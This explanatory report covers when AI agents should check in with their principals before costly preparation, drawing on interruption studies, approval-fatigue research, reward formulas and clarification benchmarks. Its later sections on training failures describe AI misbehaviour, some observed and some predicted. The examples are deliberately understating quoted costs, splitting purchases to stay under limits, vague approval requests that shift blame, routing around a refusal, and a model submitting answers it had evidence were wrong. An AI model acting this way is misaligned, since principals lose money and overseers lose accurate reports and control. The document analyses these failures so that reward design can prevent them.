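The best limit on questions depends on the model. With unlimited questions, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than seven points per unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. On telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If a user would give up three points of reward to save one unit of attention, the three most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a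 limit of one.

### Checking a question before sending it

A limit makes an agent ask less but doesn't help it choose what to ask. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a memory-guided review. Before the agent sends a question, the same model checks it against a word-for-word record of what the user has said and a summary of what the agent has found. It then approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it.

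With the same limits, the review reduced the attention cost by a further 13% and the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions rated 4 or lower for value, but only 5% of those rated 8 or higher. Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions about equally and lowered the reward compared with agents that had the same attention cost and no review.

In the shopping tasks, the review wrongly treated options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. Nearly 95% of the questions it blocked were about requirements the shopper hadn't yet mentioned. For these tasks, Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to give a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the user. This change raised the reward by 5.2 points in a test with three models. It seemed to lower the reward in a small trial on retail support, so they didn't use the change there.

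An agent with contracts to read could make the same mistake. If it finds 400 similar contracts in the principal's files, it still doesn't know whether the principal wants them read. It should drop its question only if it can point to something the principal said, or to a record such as a work order, that answers it.

### Interrupting people between tasks

The same question can be more or less disruptive depending on what the person is doing. In the 2004 paper *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey interrupted 16 people with a full-screen news quiz while they edited documents, summarised videos or searched the web. They chose the moments by first asking another group to watch recordings of such tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began.

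Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher when the quiz appeared in the middle of a step, such as typing a correction, than when it appeared between steps that most viewers had recognised. The timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took.

A larger experiment did find an effect on performance. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people tasks lasting about 30 seconds each, and interrupted half the people during tasks and the other half between tasks. Those interrupted during tasks needed 3% to 27% more time, made twice as many errors and were 31% to 106% more annoyed. Bailey and Konstan favour the explanation that finishing a task briefly frees the attention it was using. Because the tasks were so short, delaying an interruption by a few seconds was enough to avoid most of the disruption.

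Completion time is a poor measure of how much interruptions burden people. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer emails as if they were human resources managers, while a supervisor phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, people took about 20 minutes when interrupted and 23 when left alone, and they made no more errors when interrupted. However, interrupted participants wrote shorter emails and reported more stress, frustration and effort. Questions related to their work were no less disruptive than unrelated ones, so an agent shouldn't assume that a question is harmless because it concerns the principal's project.

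In the contract example, a question costs $10 for ten minutes of the principal's time, not counting any stress. The cost also depends on whether the question arrives between steps of the principal's own work, which an agent usually can't see. The people in all three experiments had to respond immediately, but an agent can send a written message and let the principal choose when to read it. This should avoid much of the disruption, as long as nothing expensive is happening in the meantime.

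### Approving out of habit

People also pay less attention to a request after seeing many like it, an effect called habituation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed such code at least ten times. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period.

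The agents may simply have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose were also the ones who commented less, which suggests that habit played some part.

Habituation may be worse for approving actions, because there is often less to look at. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 surveyed developers often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely than those who didn't.

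Some users stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, covers 290 reports. In 80 of them, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users switch on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In another 31, prompts showed a command without its effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

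Unnecessary questions make later ones less useful because they can tire the principal into approving requests without reading them. If the principal approves 40% of requests this way, the agent builds the $250 tool in those cases whatever the facts are, and the value of asking falls from $111 to about $67.

One way to reduce fatigue, listed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), is to ask about a whole plan instead of each step. An agent building the tool could ask once for $250 instead of ten times for $25. Another way is to have software confine the agent to a space where it can do little harm and automatically approve its actions there. According to the same paper, Anthropic reports that this reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. A small prepaid allowance could similarly reduce the number of requests to spend money.

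### When to ask

Developers seem to want agents to ask questions in situations where agents have caused them problems before. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers who had stepped in because an agent took too much time or money wanted a check-in when an agent exceeded the expected time or cost, compared with 20% of the other respondents. Across the whole survey, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous.

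Taken together, the evidence supports the following order of work:

1. Ask straight away about anything that would change what the finished result should be, if the agent can't look it up. For the contracts, this might be which terms the principal wants.
2. Plan the detour, estimate its price and look for missing facts in the files and earlier messages. Meanwhile, get on with any work that the task needs either way.
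3. If a question is still worth asking, send it before the first large expense, together with any others that affect the same decision.
4. During the detour, save minor questions for the end of a stage. Ask sooner if the spending so far plus the upper estimate of what remains exceeds the authorised sum.
5. Send a message that the principal can read when it suits them. Use a phone call or an alert only if the delay would cost more than the interruption.

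How urgently an agent needs to ask often depends on whether it can stop the spending itself. An agent that left the five DN42 servers running while it waited would soon have had good reason to disturb its principal, but if it shut them down first, it could wait until morning to ask.

### What to put in the message

A request for a costly detour should explain what the preparation is for, what it is likely to cost, what the agent would do otherwise, which option it recommends and the most it will spend before asking again. For the $250 tool, a good message might read:

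> Will you need at least 180 more contracts like these 20 read? If not, I'll just read these 20, which costs $40. I've already started on them. If so, I suggest also building a tool to extract the renewal dates and payment deadlines. It would cost another $250, with about a 30% chance that it doesn't work and the money is lost. If it works, it saves $2 on each further contract. I won't start building it unless you say yes, and I won't spend more than $250 on it without asking you again.

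The message begins with the one fact that only the principal knows. It gives a threshold, so the principal doesn't have to work out whether the answer is 300 or 500. The threshold of 180 is the break-even point of 179 contracts, rounded up. It excludes the 20 in hand because the agent may have finished reading them by the time the answer arrives. The message gives a single price because the example fixes it at $250. An agent that had to estimate the price would give a range, such as $180 to $250, and base the threshold on the upper end.

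A poor message might read:

> I can process these contracts much more efficiently with a custom extraction pipeline. Shall I go ahead?

The principal can't tell from this message that the tool costs six times as much as the job, and the word "efficiently" encourages them to agree. The agent also learns nothing about future contracts from a yes. If the principal always agreed to messages like this one, they would gain $48 on average after subtracting $10 for the interruption, compared with about $159 if they answered the good message promptly and accurately.

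Whether to include a recommendation is debatable. Yan's experiment used prompts that described each action without recommending approval, partly because people who are tired of prompts may pay them little attention. They could easily start agreeing with recommendations by default. But without a recommendation, the principal has to redo the agent's arithmetic. The good message avoids much of the problem by tying its recommendation to a fact the principal has to supply, though nobody seems to have tested this wording.

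The message should also say what approving the action will do. Wu and colleagues suggest showing which files or resources an action will change, and found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone. An agent that wants to rent a server could say when it will shut the server down and that money already spent on it can't be recovered.

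### Combining questions

One message with two related questions is usually easier for the principal than two messages an hour apart. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a message counted once towards the limit however many questions it contained. In the shopping tasks, agents allowed a single message kept 93% of the gain from asking, because they could ask about size, colour and price together. In the customer support tasks, they kept only 20% to 35%. However, the readability rating favours messages that ask for one thing over long lists of questions.

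An agent should ask questions together if they affect the same decision and the same person can answer them. Sometimes it can combine them into one question. For example, if a tool is worthwhile only when many more contracts are coming and they share the layout of the first 20, the agent can ask whether at least 180 more contracts with that layout are coming. If the answer is no, the tool isn't worthwhile, and the agent doesn't need to know which condition failed.

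An agent should let the principal approve each permission separately. If one message asks for $250 and for administrator rights over the document store, the principal may mean a quick "yes, fine" to cover only one of them. The agent can put both requests in the same message, but it should number them and act only on those the principal clearly approves.

### Waiting for an answer

While it waits, the agent should continue work that is useful whatever the answer is, and stop anything that keeps incurring charges. It should also allow for slow replies. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers' median time to review an agent's code rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. If replies take 14 hours and the tool takes ten hours to build, the agent has to ask at least a day before the contracts are due. In its message, the agent should tell the principal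 when an answer will stop being useful.

An agent shouldn't treat silence as approval. In the customer service tests, agents that reached their question limit received an instruction from the system to continue with reasonable defaults and their best judgement. That works for small details such as a date format, but if nobody answers a question about a costly detour, the agent should take the direct route. It is reasonable to send one reminder shortly before the deadline if a lot of money depends on the answer.

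Falling back on the direct route may cost the principal very little. Suppose the agent hears nothing and reads the 20 contracts for $40. If the other 400 turn up later, it can propose the tool again. A tool built for those 400 alone still gains $310 on average, $28 less than one built at the start. With a 50% chance that they turn up, this approach is worth $155 on average before subtracting the cost of any later question, compared with $159 for asking at the start, after subtracting the cost of the interruption.

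The first question is worth $111 if the agent must build the tool now or never. If the agent can wait for the contracts to arrive, the question is worth only about $14. An early question is most valuable when the agent can't prepare later, for instance if the 400 contracts will arrive on Thursday and the principal needs them read by Friday.

A refusal can be harder to interpret than silence. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when denied permission. Users may see this as overreach if they objected to the action's purpose, not just its method. If the principal refuses the $250 tool, the agent shouldn't build a similar one in five instalments of $50. It should read the contracts directly and record the refusal so that it doesn't ask again unless something relevant changes, such as several hundred more contracts arriving.

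## Training an agent to check in

The usual ways of training language models reward acting immediately, so models don't learn to ask good questions just by getting better at their tasks.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same message, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters see the conversation so far but not what happens next. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this makes it hard to tell how useful a clarifying question is. Raters may choose a complete answer that guesses the user's meaning over a question that doesn't give them an answer yet.

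Developers also train agents on tasks that software can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. These tasks usually have no user to ask, and the instructions contain everything the agent needs. Even if a detail is missing, an agent that guesses it correctly scores the same as one that asked, as Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, an agent that spends $250 also earns the same reward as one that spends $40.

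### Scoring a question by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi scored each reply by how the conversation turned out:

1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same query.
2. Simulated users, each expecting a different answer, reply to each question.
3. The model uses each reply to give a final answer.
4. A question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer's score is the share who expected that answer.
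5. The model learns to prefer the reply with the higher score. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose ten people ask who won the football final, and six mean soccer. A direct answer can satisfy at most six of them, while asking which sport they mean can satisfy all ten. If all ten mean soccer, asking satisfies no more people than answering directly, so the direct answer is preferred.

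The researchers trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 questions based on real Google searches. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of expected answers it found. Llama 3 scored 24.8 when it answered directly and 31.5 after learning from examples of clarifying questions. Further training with a reward model based on ratings of single replies left it at 30.9, while scoring clarifying questions by later turns in the conversation raised it to 36.5. For the other two models, ratings of single replies helped a little and scoring by later turns helped more.

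Those models always asked. Versions that could choose asked about 56% to 61% of the time and scored much lower, from 24.3 to 29.1. The Llama 2 version was barely better than chance at matching human judgements of which questions were ambiguous (53.7%, against 52.1% for random choices). It was somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%). The training therefore taught the models what to ask more successfully than when to ask.

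Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. To score a reply, they simulate several ways the conversation might continue over the next few turns, then average the reward:

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement.

The weight λ sets the penalty for the text that the user reads and writes. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. In one case, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. A reply that guessed the details got a higher ordinary helpfulness rating, but a reply that asked about them scored higher when the next two turns were taken into account.

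After this training, Llama 3.1 8B solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems in simulated conversations, up from 11.0%, and used about 30% fewer tokens. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised its score only to 12.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

The trained model also asked too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The engagement rating may have contributed, since it can reward interaction for its own sake. The token penalty is also capped at 1. A similar cap would be dangerous in a reward for detours, because an agent that had reached it could rent more servers at no further penalty.

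### Examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning

Researchers train agents to ask in three main ways, often one after another. In supervised training, they collect histories that stop at a decision, add the right next action, and train the model to predict it. In the contract example, a history with the $250 tool would be followed by a question about future contracts, and one with the $40 tool would be followed by the agent starting to build. The examples have to include both kinds, since a model trained only on questions will learn to ask every time.

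With preference pairs, the model sees two possible actions after the same history and learns to favour the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))]).

Here π is the probability the model now assigns to an action, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the better action becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

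In the contract example, failing to ask before building the $250 tool costs the principal $101 on average, while asking before building the $40 tool costs $4. DPO weights the two mistakes equally, so a designer should give more weight to the expensive ones.

Reinforcement learning lets the agent try things out:

1. The designer writes a scenario and gives the hidden facts to a simulated user, a language model that plays the principal.
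2. The agent attempts the scenario several times and can ask the simulated user questions.
3. Software calculates a reward for each attempt from the result, the costs and the questions.
4. The training algorithm makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

This creates a difficulty for questions, as the $250 tool example shows. The table shows the average reward for each action, which depends on a fact the agent can't see.

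| Hidden fact | Direct route | Build at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 more contracts are coming | $0 | +$338 | +$328 |
| No more are coming | $0 | −$222 | −$10 |
| Average | $0 | +$58 | +$159 |

Asking is never the best action in hindsight. If more contracts are coming, the agent should have built the tool straight away, and if not, it should have started reading. Asking is best only on average, so a designer who labelled each case after seeing how it turned out would mark every question as a mistake. The training data therefore has to include both versions of the scenario, with nothing visible that distinguishes them. Zhang, Knox and Choi do the same by averaging over users who want different answers.

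### A reward for detours

A reward for an agent that spends its principal's money could be

reward = V − M − a × T − b × Q − c × U.

V is what the finished work is worth to the principal, including any later savings from a tool. M is the money spent, including on the agent's own computation. T is the delay in hours, Q is the number of minutes the principal spends on questions, and U is the amount in dollars the agent committed without authorisation. The designer chooses the weights a, b and c, which convert everything into dollars.

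The weight b controls how often the agent asks. If b is $1 a minute, a ten-minute question costs $10, and the agent learns to ask before building the $250 tool but not the $40 one. If b is zero, it learns to ask before both. If b is above $11.10 a minute, the question costs more than the $111 the answer is worth, so the agent never asks.

The weight *a* discourages slow preparation. If the $250 tool takes ten hours to build and each hour of delay costs the principal $6, building it immediately loses $2 on average instead of gaining $58. The agent should still ask, because the tool would be worth $278 if more contracts were coming.

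The charge for unauthorised commitments matters most when the agent is confident. If the agent is 99% sure that more contracts are coming, building the $250 tool at once is worth about $332 on average, and asking first is worth about $325. Without the charge, it would learn to build without asking, even if the principal had never agreed to the expense. With c at 0.1, the charge on the unauthorised $250 is $25, which lowers the value of building at once to about $307 and makes asking the better choice.

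The agent may still choose to pay the charge rather than ask. If waiting for an answer also caused a delay that cost $100, the agent would gain about $108 by not asking and lose only $25. A higher c makes this rarer, but only a hard cap rules it out.

The money term has to include every kind of spending, because the agent will learn to use more of whatever isn't counted. For example, if its own computation isn't counted, the agent may search through files for hours to avoid asking a question that costs $10.

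Research on learning to defer, in which a system can pass a case to an expert, uses a simpler formula with the same kind of penalty for asking. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the system's loss is its own error if it decides alone, or the expert's error plus a fixed penalty if it asks. Asking wherever the system is most uncertain isn't the best policy, because the expert may not know either. A simulated principal should therefore sometimes reply "I don't know", so that the agent learns to recognise questions the principal can't answer.

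### Pricing questions by effort

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) based the penalty for a question on how hard it was for the user to answer. They had a language model make detailed tasks vague, which shortened software problems from an average of 194 words to 11. The simulated user kept the original description. A question took low effort if the original description answered it, medium effort if the user had to think and then couldn't answer, and high effort if the user would have had to do work such as reading code.

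The agent earned a reward for completing the task, plus 0.05 if all its questions were low-effort. It lost 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. It also earned a reward for respecting the user's preferences, such as asking one question at a time or none at all.

| Reward for questions | Average number of questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 51% |
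| Penalty | 0.81 | 90% |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 93% |

The penalty removed most of the bad questions but also cut the number of good ones from 2.39 to 0.72. The bonus raised that number to 1.02.

In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, to find the parts of a program that needed changing. Its score rose from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100, and the share of sessions that took little effort from the user rose from 44% to 76%. When they rewarded only task success, with no penalty for questions, the score was about the same (56.8), but the share of low-effort sessions was only 42%. The fully trained agent asked at least one question on every vague task, up from half, and still seldom asked when the instructions were precise.

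Sun and colleagues limited the total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts. A failed attempt already has a reward close to zero, so even a high-effort question can hardly lower it. The same floor would be risky in a reward for detours, because an agent whose detour was failing could keep using resources with almost no penalty, when the principal would most want it to stop.

The agent was also tested with real people, in 300 sessions with 33 participants who had programming experience. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents, and participants rated the number of questions as about right 79% of the time. Its overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. However, it asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, after asking hardly any in training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to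 the difference between simulated and real effort. Some participants also complained that the agent asked generic questions and repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

### Giving credit to early questions

A question may earn no reward when the agent asks it but still make later success possible. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *UserRL*, using eight simulated settings that included booking travel and guessing what a user is thinking of. When they rewarded each turn only for the points it earned, most turns received no reward and training collapsed.

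Their best method gave every turn in a conversation the same credit and scored the whole conversation by

score = Σ γ^(j−1) × r_j,

where r_j is the number of points earned on turn j and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a point earned on the third turn counts for 0.81 and one on the fifth for 0.66. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.565 across the eight settings, compared with 0.508 when late points counted in full.

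The discount reduces the reward with every turn, so Qian and colleagues needed no separate penalty for questions. But the reduction is a percentage of the reward. A turn that takes $10 off the reward for a $100 job would take $1,000 off the reward for a $10,000 job, although a question takes the same amount of the principal's time in both cases. An agent trained this way could ask too little when the stakes are high, so a fixed penalty per question is better for detours.

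The models also needed examples first. Qian and colleagues started them on 1,000 conversations from each of the five training settings, with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the user. Models trained without this step stopped improving early.

Two of the trained models did better with real people than with simulated ones. In the guessing game, the larger model scored 0.56 with the simulated user and 0.78 with real people, because people volunteered hints while the simulated user mostly answered yes or no. A busy principal may volunteer less than someone enjoying a game.

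### HiL-Bench

The tasks in HiL-Bench have gaps that an agent discovers only as it works. Annotators took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five details in each. One database task, for instance, requires counting "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person questions, but the person reveals a detail only if a question targets it. Agents that couldn't ask questions almost never passed a task.

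Trinh and colleagues score the questions with

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of questions that target a missing detail, and recall is the share of missing details that the agent asks about. An agent that finds four of five missing details by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

Given all the details, the four models in the main experiment solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for details, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks. The table shows a selection from a longer list of models and combines both kinds of task.

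| Model | Tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

The older GPT models mostly failed because they didn't notice that anything was missing, but Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model released since then, sometimes noticed and still didn't ask. In 8 of 20 database failures that the researchers attributed to pursuing the wrong goal or making things up, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

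Trinh and colleagues then used a version of the score to train the open model Qwen3 32B. The agent earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a missing detail and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of missing details it had asked about. They trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved. Each version also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, so it had learned more than which details tend to be missing from one kind of task.

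This reward encourages frequent questions. In a task with four missing details, a useful question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, while a useless one loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of being useful, whether the expense ahead is $40 or $250. Every task also has at least three missing details, so the agent could learn that there is always something to ask about. Sun and colleagues guarded against this by including some tasks with precise instructions.

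*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026) describes a more graded reward, based on how much the user's reply helps a fixed reference model reach the right answer, compared with the same conversation without the reply. The reference model stays fixed because the reward could otherwise drift as the agent changes. The reward distinguishes very useful questions from slightly useful ones, but someone still has to convert usefulness into money before an agent can compare it with the price of a detour.

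### Training the estimates

An agent that asks at the right time still needs a good estimate to put in its message. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to estimate how many more tokens an attempt at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban would take. They started with 794 examples, each pairing an unfinished attempt with the right answer, which was either a range around the true figure or "impossible". The model's accuracy at judging whether it could still finish within the budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%.

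They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

- 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible"
- 1.8 times the score for ranges that they had used to test the larger models
- 0 for anything else.

The share of ranges containing the true cost rose from 10.5% in the original model to 37% after training on the examples and 47% after reinforcement learning. Training can raise the share further. A model trained on spending in the Warehouse simulation reached 78.5%. Another model, trained on examples with much wider ranges, reached over 90%, but its ranges were too wide to be much use.

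The reward itself favoured narrow ranges. One version of the Sokoban model produced ranges that contained the true cost only 28% of the time, yet it earned a higher average reward (0.289) than the version that reached 47% (0.264). This is the wrong incentive for an agent that quotes prices. It would be better to train a single upper estimate with

penalty = 9 × shortfall if the estimate is too low, or 1 × excess if it is too high.

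If the true cost is $250, an estimate of $220 gets a penalty of 270 and an estimate of $280 gets a penalty of 30. The average penalty is lowest when the estimate has a 90% chance of being above the true cost.

Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. The model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned an average of 0.1 (0.2 on half the cases), compared with 0.02 for the original model. An agent that learned about detours by trial and error alone could settle into a similar habit, such as always taking the direct route.

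The skill also transferred poorly, with models trained to estimate on one task keeping only 17% to 36% of their reward on another. An agent trained to estimate the cost of writing programs may therefore need separate training to estimate the cost of renting servers.

### What goes wrong

Researchers have observed some training failures. Others are predictions based on how an agent could earn more reward, and none of these experiments tested for them.

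| Failure | How it would show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Asking too much when questions are free | Many questions, about half of them poor | Observed |
| Giving the same answer every time | "Impossible" in every case | Observed |
| Failing to transfer to real people | People find the questions harder than the simulated user did | Observed in part |
| Asking what the simulated user likes | Rewards rise while real users' ratings don't | Predicted |
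| Understating costs | Quotes to the principal are lower than the agent's private forecasts | Low estimates observed, deliberate understatement predicted |
| Splitting purchases | Many payments just under the threshold | Predicted |
| Asking to shift blame | Vague requests for approval just before risky steps | Predicted |

The evidence on transfer to real people is mixed. People in the CollabLLM and UserRL studies had good experiences with the trained models, while those who used Sun and colleagues' agent liked it but found more of its questions demanding. That agent was trained with GPT-5 Nano as the user. With four other OpenAI models in that role, its task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, so it hadn't merely adapted to one model. But language models may all behave in ways that people don't, such as tolerating long messages.

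The last three failures in the table could result from a badly defined charge for unauthorised commitments. If any "yes" cancels the charge, the agent can avoid a $250 charge (when c = 1) by sending a $10 message such as "Shall I go ahead?" The principal then shares the blame for a decision they didn't understand. To remove this incentive, an approval should cover only the amount and purpose stated in the message.

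The same rule discourages understating costs. An agent is more likely to get approval for a $250 tool if it quotes $100. But if only the quoted $100 counts as authorised, the agent is penalised for spending the other $150 unless it asks again.

If the penalty applies only to single purchases above some limit, an agent can avoid it by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones. The penalty should therefore depend on the total spent for the same purpose. To check a trained agent, a tester could lower the limit from $50 to $30. If the agent's payments shrink to just under $30, it is probably splitting purchases to stay below the limit.

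### What developers disclose

The training methods here come from research papers. Some have authors at companies, including Microsoft (CollabLLM), Salesforce (UserRL) and Scale AI (HiL-Bench), but the papers mostly describe training small or open models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution explain when a model should ask, without giving a reward formula or a penalty for asking. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and the coding products Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, as Trinh and colleagues note. These features let a model ask, but they don't show how its developer trained it to decide when to ask.

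### Paired data for detours

The experiments on asking mostly gave the agent incomplete information, and none penalized it for committing the user's money. To teach an agent when to ask before costly preparation, a training set would have to add prices, budgets and a user who can refuse. It should consist of pairs of scenarios with a single difference that changes what the agent should do. Otherwise the agent could learn a shortcut, such as asking whenever it sees the word "tool".

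The pairs below are based on the contract example. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the tool costs $250, the principal has authorised up to $300 for preparation, and the agent doesn't know whether more contracts are coming.

| What differs | The agent should ask | The agent should not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The tool costs $250 | The tool costs $40 |
| Records | The files don't mention future work | A work order confirms 400 more contracts |
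| Authority, with the work order | The limit is $80 | The limit is $300 |
| Principal's knowledge | The principal plans the work | The principal has said they won't know until next month |
| Access, with the work order | The tool needs rights to the whole document store | The tool needs only a folder the agent can already read |

To label the scenarios, a designer has to know the outcome with and without the question. *Ask on Demand* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI agents that ask each other for help. It estimates the team's reward and remaining cost with and without each request, and labels the request "approve" if it raises the reward, or if it lowers the cost and leaves the reward unchanged. Under this rule, even a tiny increase in reward justifies any cost, so a version for detours should combine reward and cost into one dollar figure.

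Comparing the two choices under identical conditions also saves a lot of computation. For the $250 tool, asking first is better than building at once by an average of $101, but single runs vary by hundreds of dollars, depending on whether the tool works and whether more contracts arrive. With separate runs, about 100 of each choice would be needed to distinguish the difference from chance at two standard errors. If both runs in a pair have the same random outcomes, about five pairs are enough.

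The simulated principal should be as difficult as a real one, sometimes taking 14 hours to reply, refusing without giving a reason, or approving a message it hasn't read. Designers could base this behavior on records of how people answer real agents, and hold back some people's records to test whether the agent copes with people it wasn't trained on. The reward should depend on what the principal would have wanted with full information, so that the agent gains nothing from a careless "yes".

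## Measuring check-in behaviour

A developer who has trained an agent to check in needs to know whether it asks when it should, stays quiet when it should, asks in time, and keeps its preparation in proportion to the task. A good result on one of these can hide a bad result on another. For example, an agent can avoid missing any questions by always asking, or avoid excessive preparation by never preparing.

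### How the metric changes the verdict

Suppose a tester runs two agents on the same 100 tasks, 40 of which warrant a question. Agent A asks on 50 tasks, including 30 of the 40. Agent B asks on all 100. As in HiL-Bench, precision is the share of an agent's questions that were warranted, recall is the share of warranted questions that it asked, and F1 combines the two. Suppose also that each question costs the principal $10 and each warranted question the agent fails to ask costs $80.

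| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Cost of questions asked | $500 | $1,000 |
| Cost of questions missed | $800 | $0 |
| Total cost | $1,300 | $1,000 |

Agent A has the better F1, but Agent B costs the principal $300 less. F1 doesn't factor in what each type of error costs, and here a missed question costs eight times as much as an unnecessary one. Agent B is cheaper whenever that ratio is above five. For comparison, a perfect agent would cost $400 and one that never asked would cost $3,200.

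If a missed question costs $80, the two agents cost the same when each question costs $16. A principal for whom each question costs more than that should prefer Agent A. Zhang and colleagues, who studied limits on questions, recommend reporting such a break-even price because a tester doesn't know how much each user values their attention.

Agent B's total is also correct only if the principal reads the hundredth question as carefully as the first. If constant questions led the principal to approve one in ten of the warranted requests without reading them, Agent B's total would rise by $320, making it slightly more expensive than Agent A.

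The timing of questions can also reverse which agent does better. Suppose Agent A asked six of its 30 warranted questions after it had already spent the money. If the tester counts those six as missed, Agent A's F1 falls to 0.53 and its cost rises to $1,780, making it worse than Agent B on both measures. Recall also weights every missed question equally, whether the agent went on to spend $15 or $6,531. A tester should therefore report how much money the agent committed without asking, as well as how often it failed to ask.

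Spending in proportion is the hardest of the four to score, because a sensible purchase can turn out badly. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark the unnecessary parts of recorded runs. They use "detour" for exploration that looked reasonable at the time but turned out unnecessary, and count it separately from strict waste, such as reading an unchanged file twice.

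The labels were checked by deleting the strict waste from the early part of a run and letting the agent continue. The agent's success rate didn't change on software problems, but it fell from 75% to 66% in one of three tests on another set of tasks. The check didn't cover detours.

The $250 extraction tool has a 30% chance of failing. If it fails, anyone judging by results would call it a waste, even if the decision to build it was right. A fair score compares the agent's choice with the best choice available given what it could have known.

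### LHAW

Many tests of asking start with a complete task and take something out. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automated this in three steps:

1. A language model picks out pieces of information in the instructions and labels each one as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or context. It scores each piece for how much harm a wrong guess would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work it out (guessability). The pieces with the highest criticality × (1 − guessability) are the best candidates for removal.
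2. The model deletes a piece or makes it less specific. If the instructions give an exact colour code for some cells, the new version might leave out the colour, mention "a specific shade of blue" or ask for "an appropriate color".
3. Agents attempt the new version several times without being able to ask, and their results decide its class.

A task is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if at least one succeeds but the results vary, and benign if the agent reliably succeeds despite the missing detail. Pu and colleagues discard a version if removing the detail only creates a different task. For example, if "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists every user has done what it was told.

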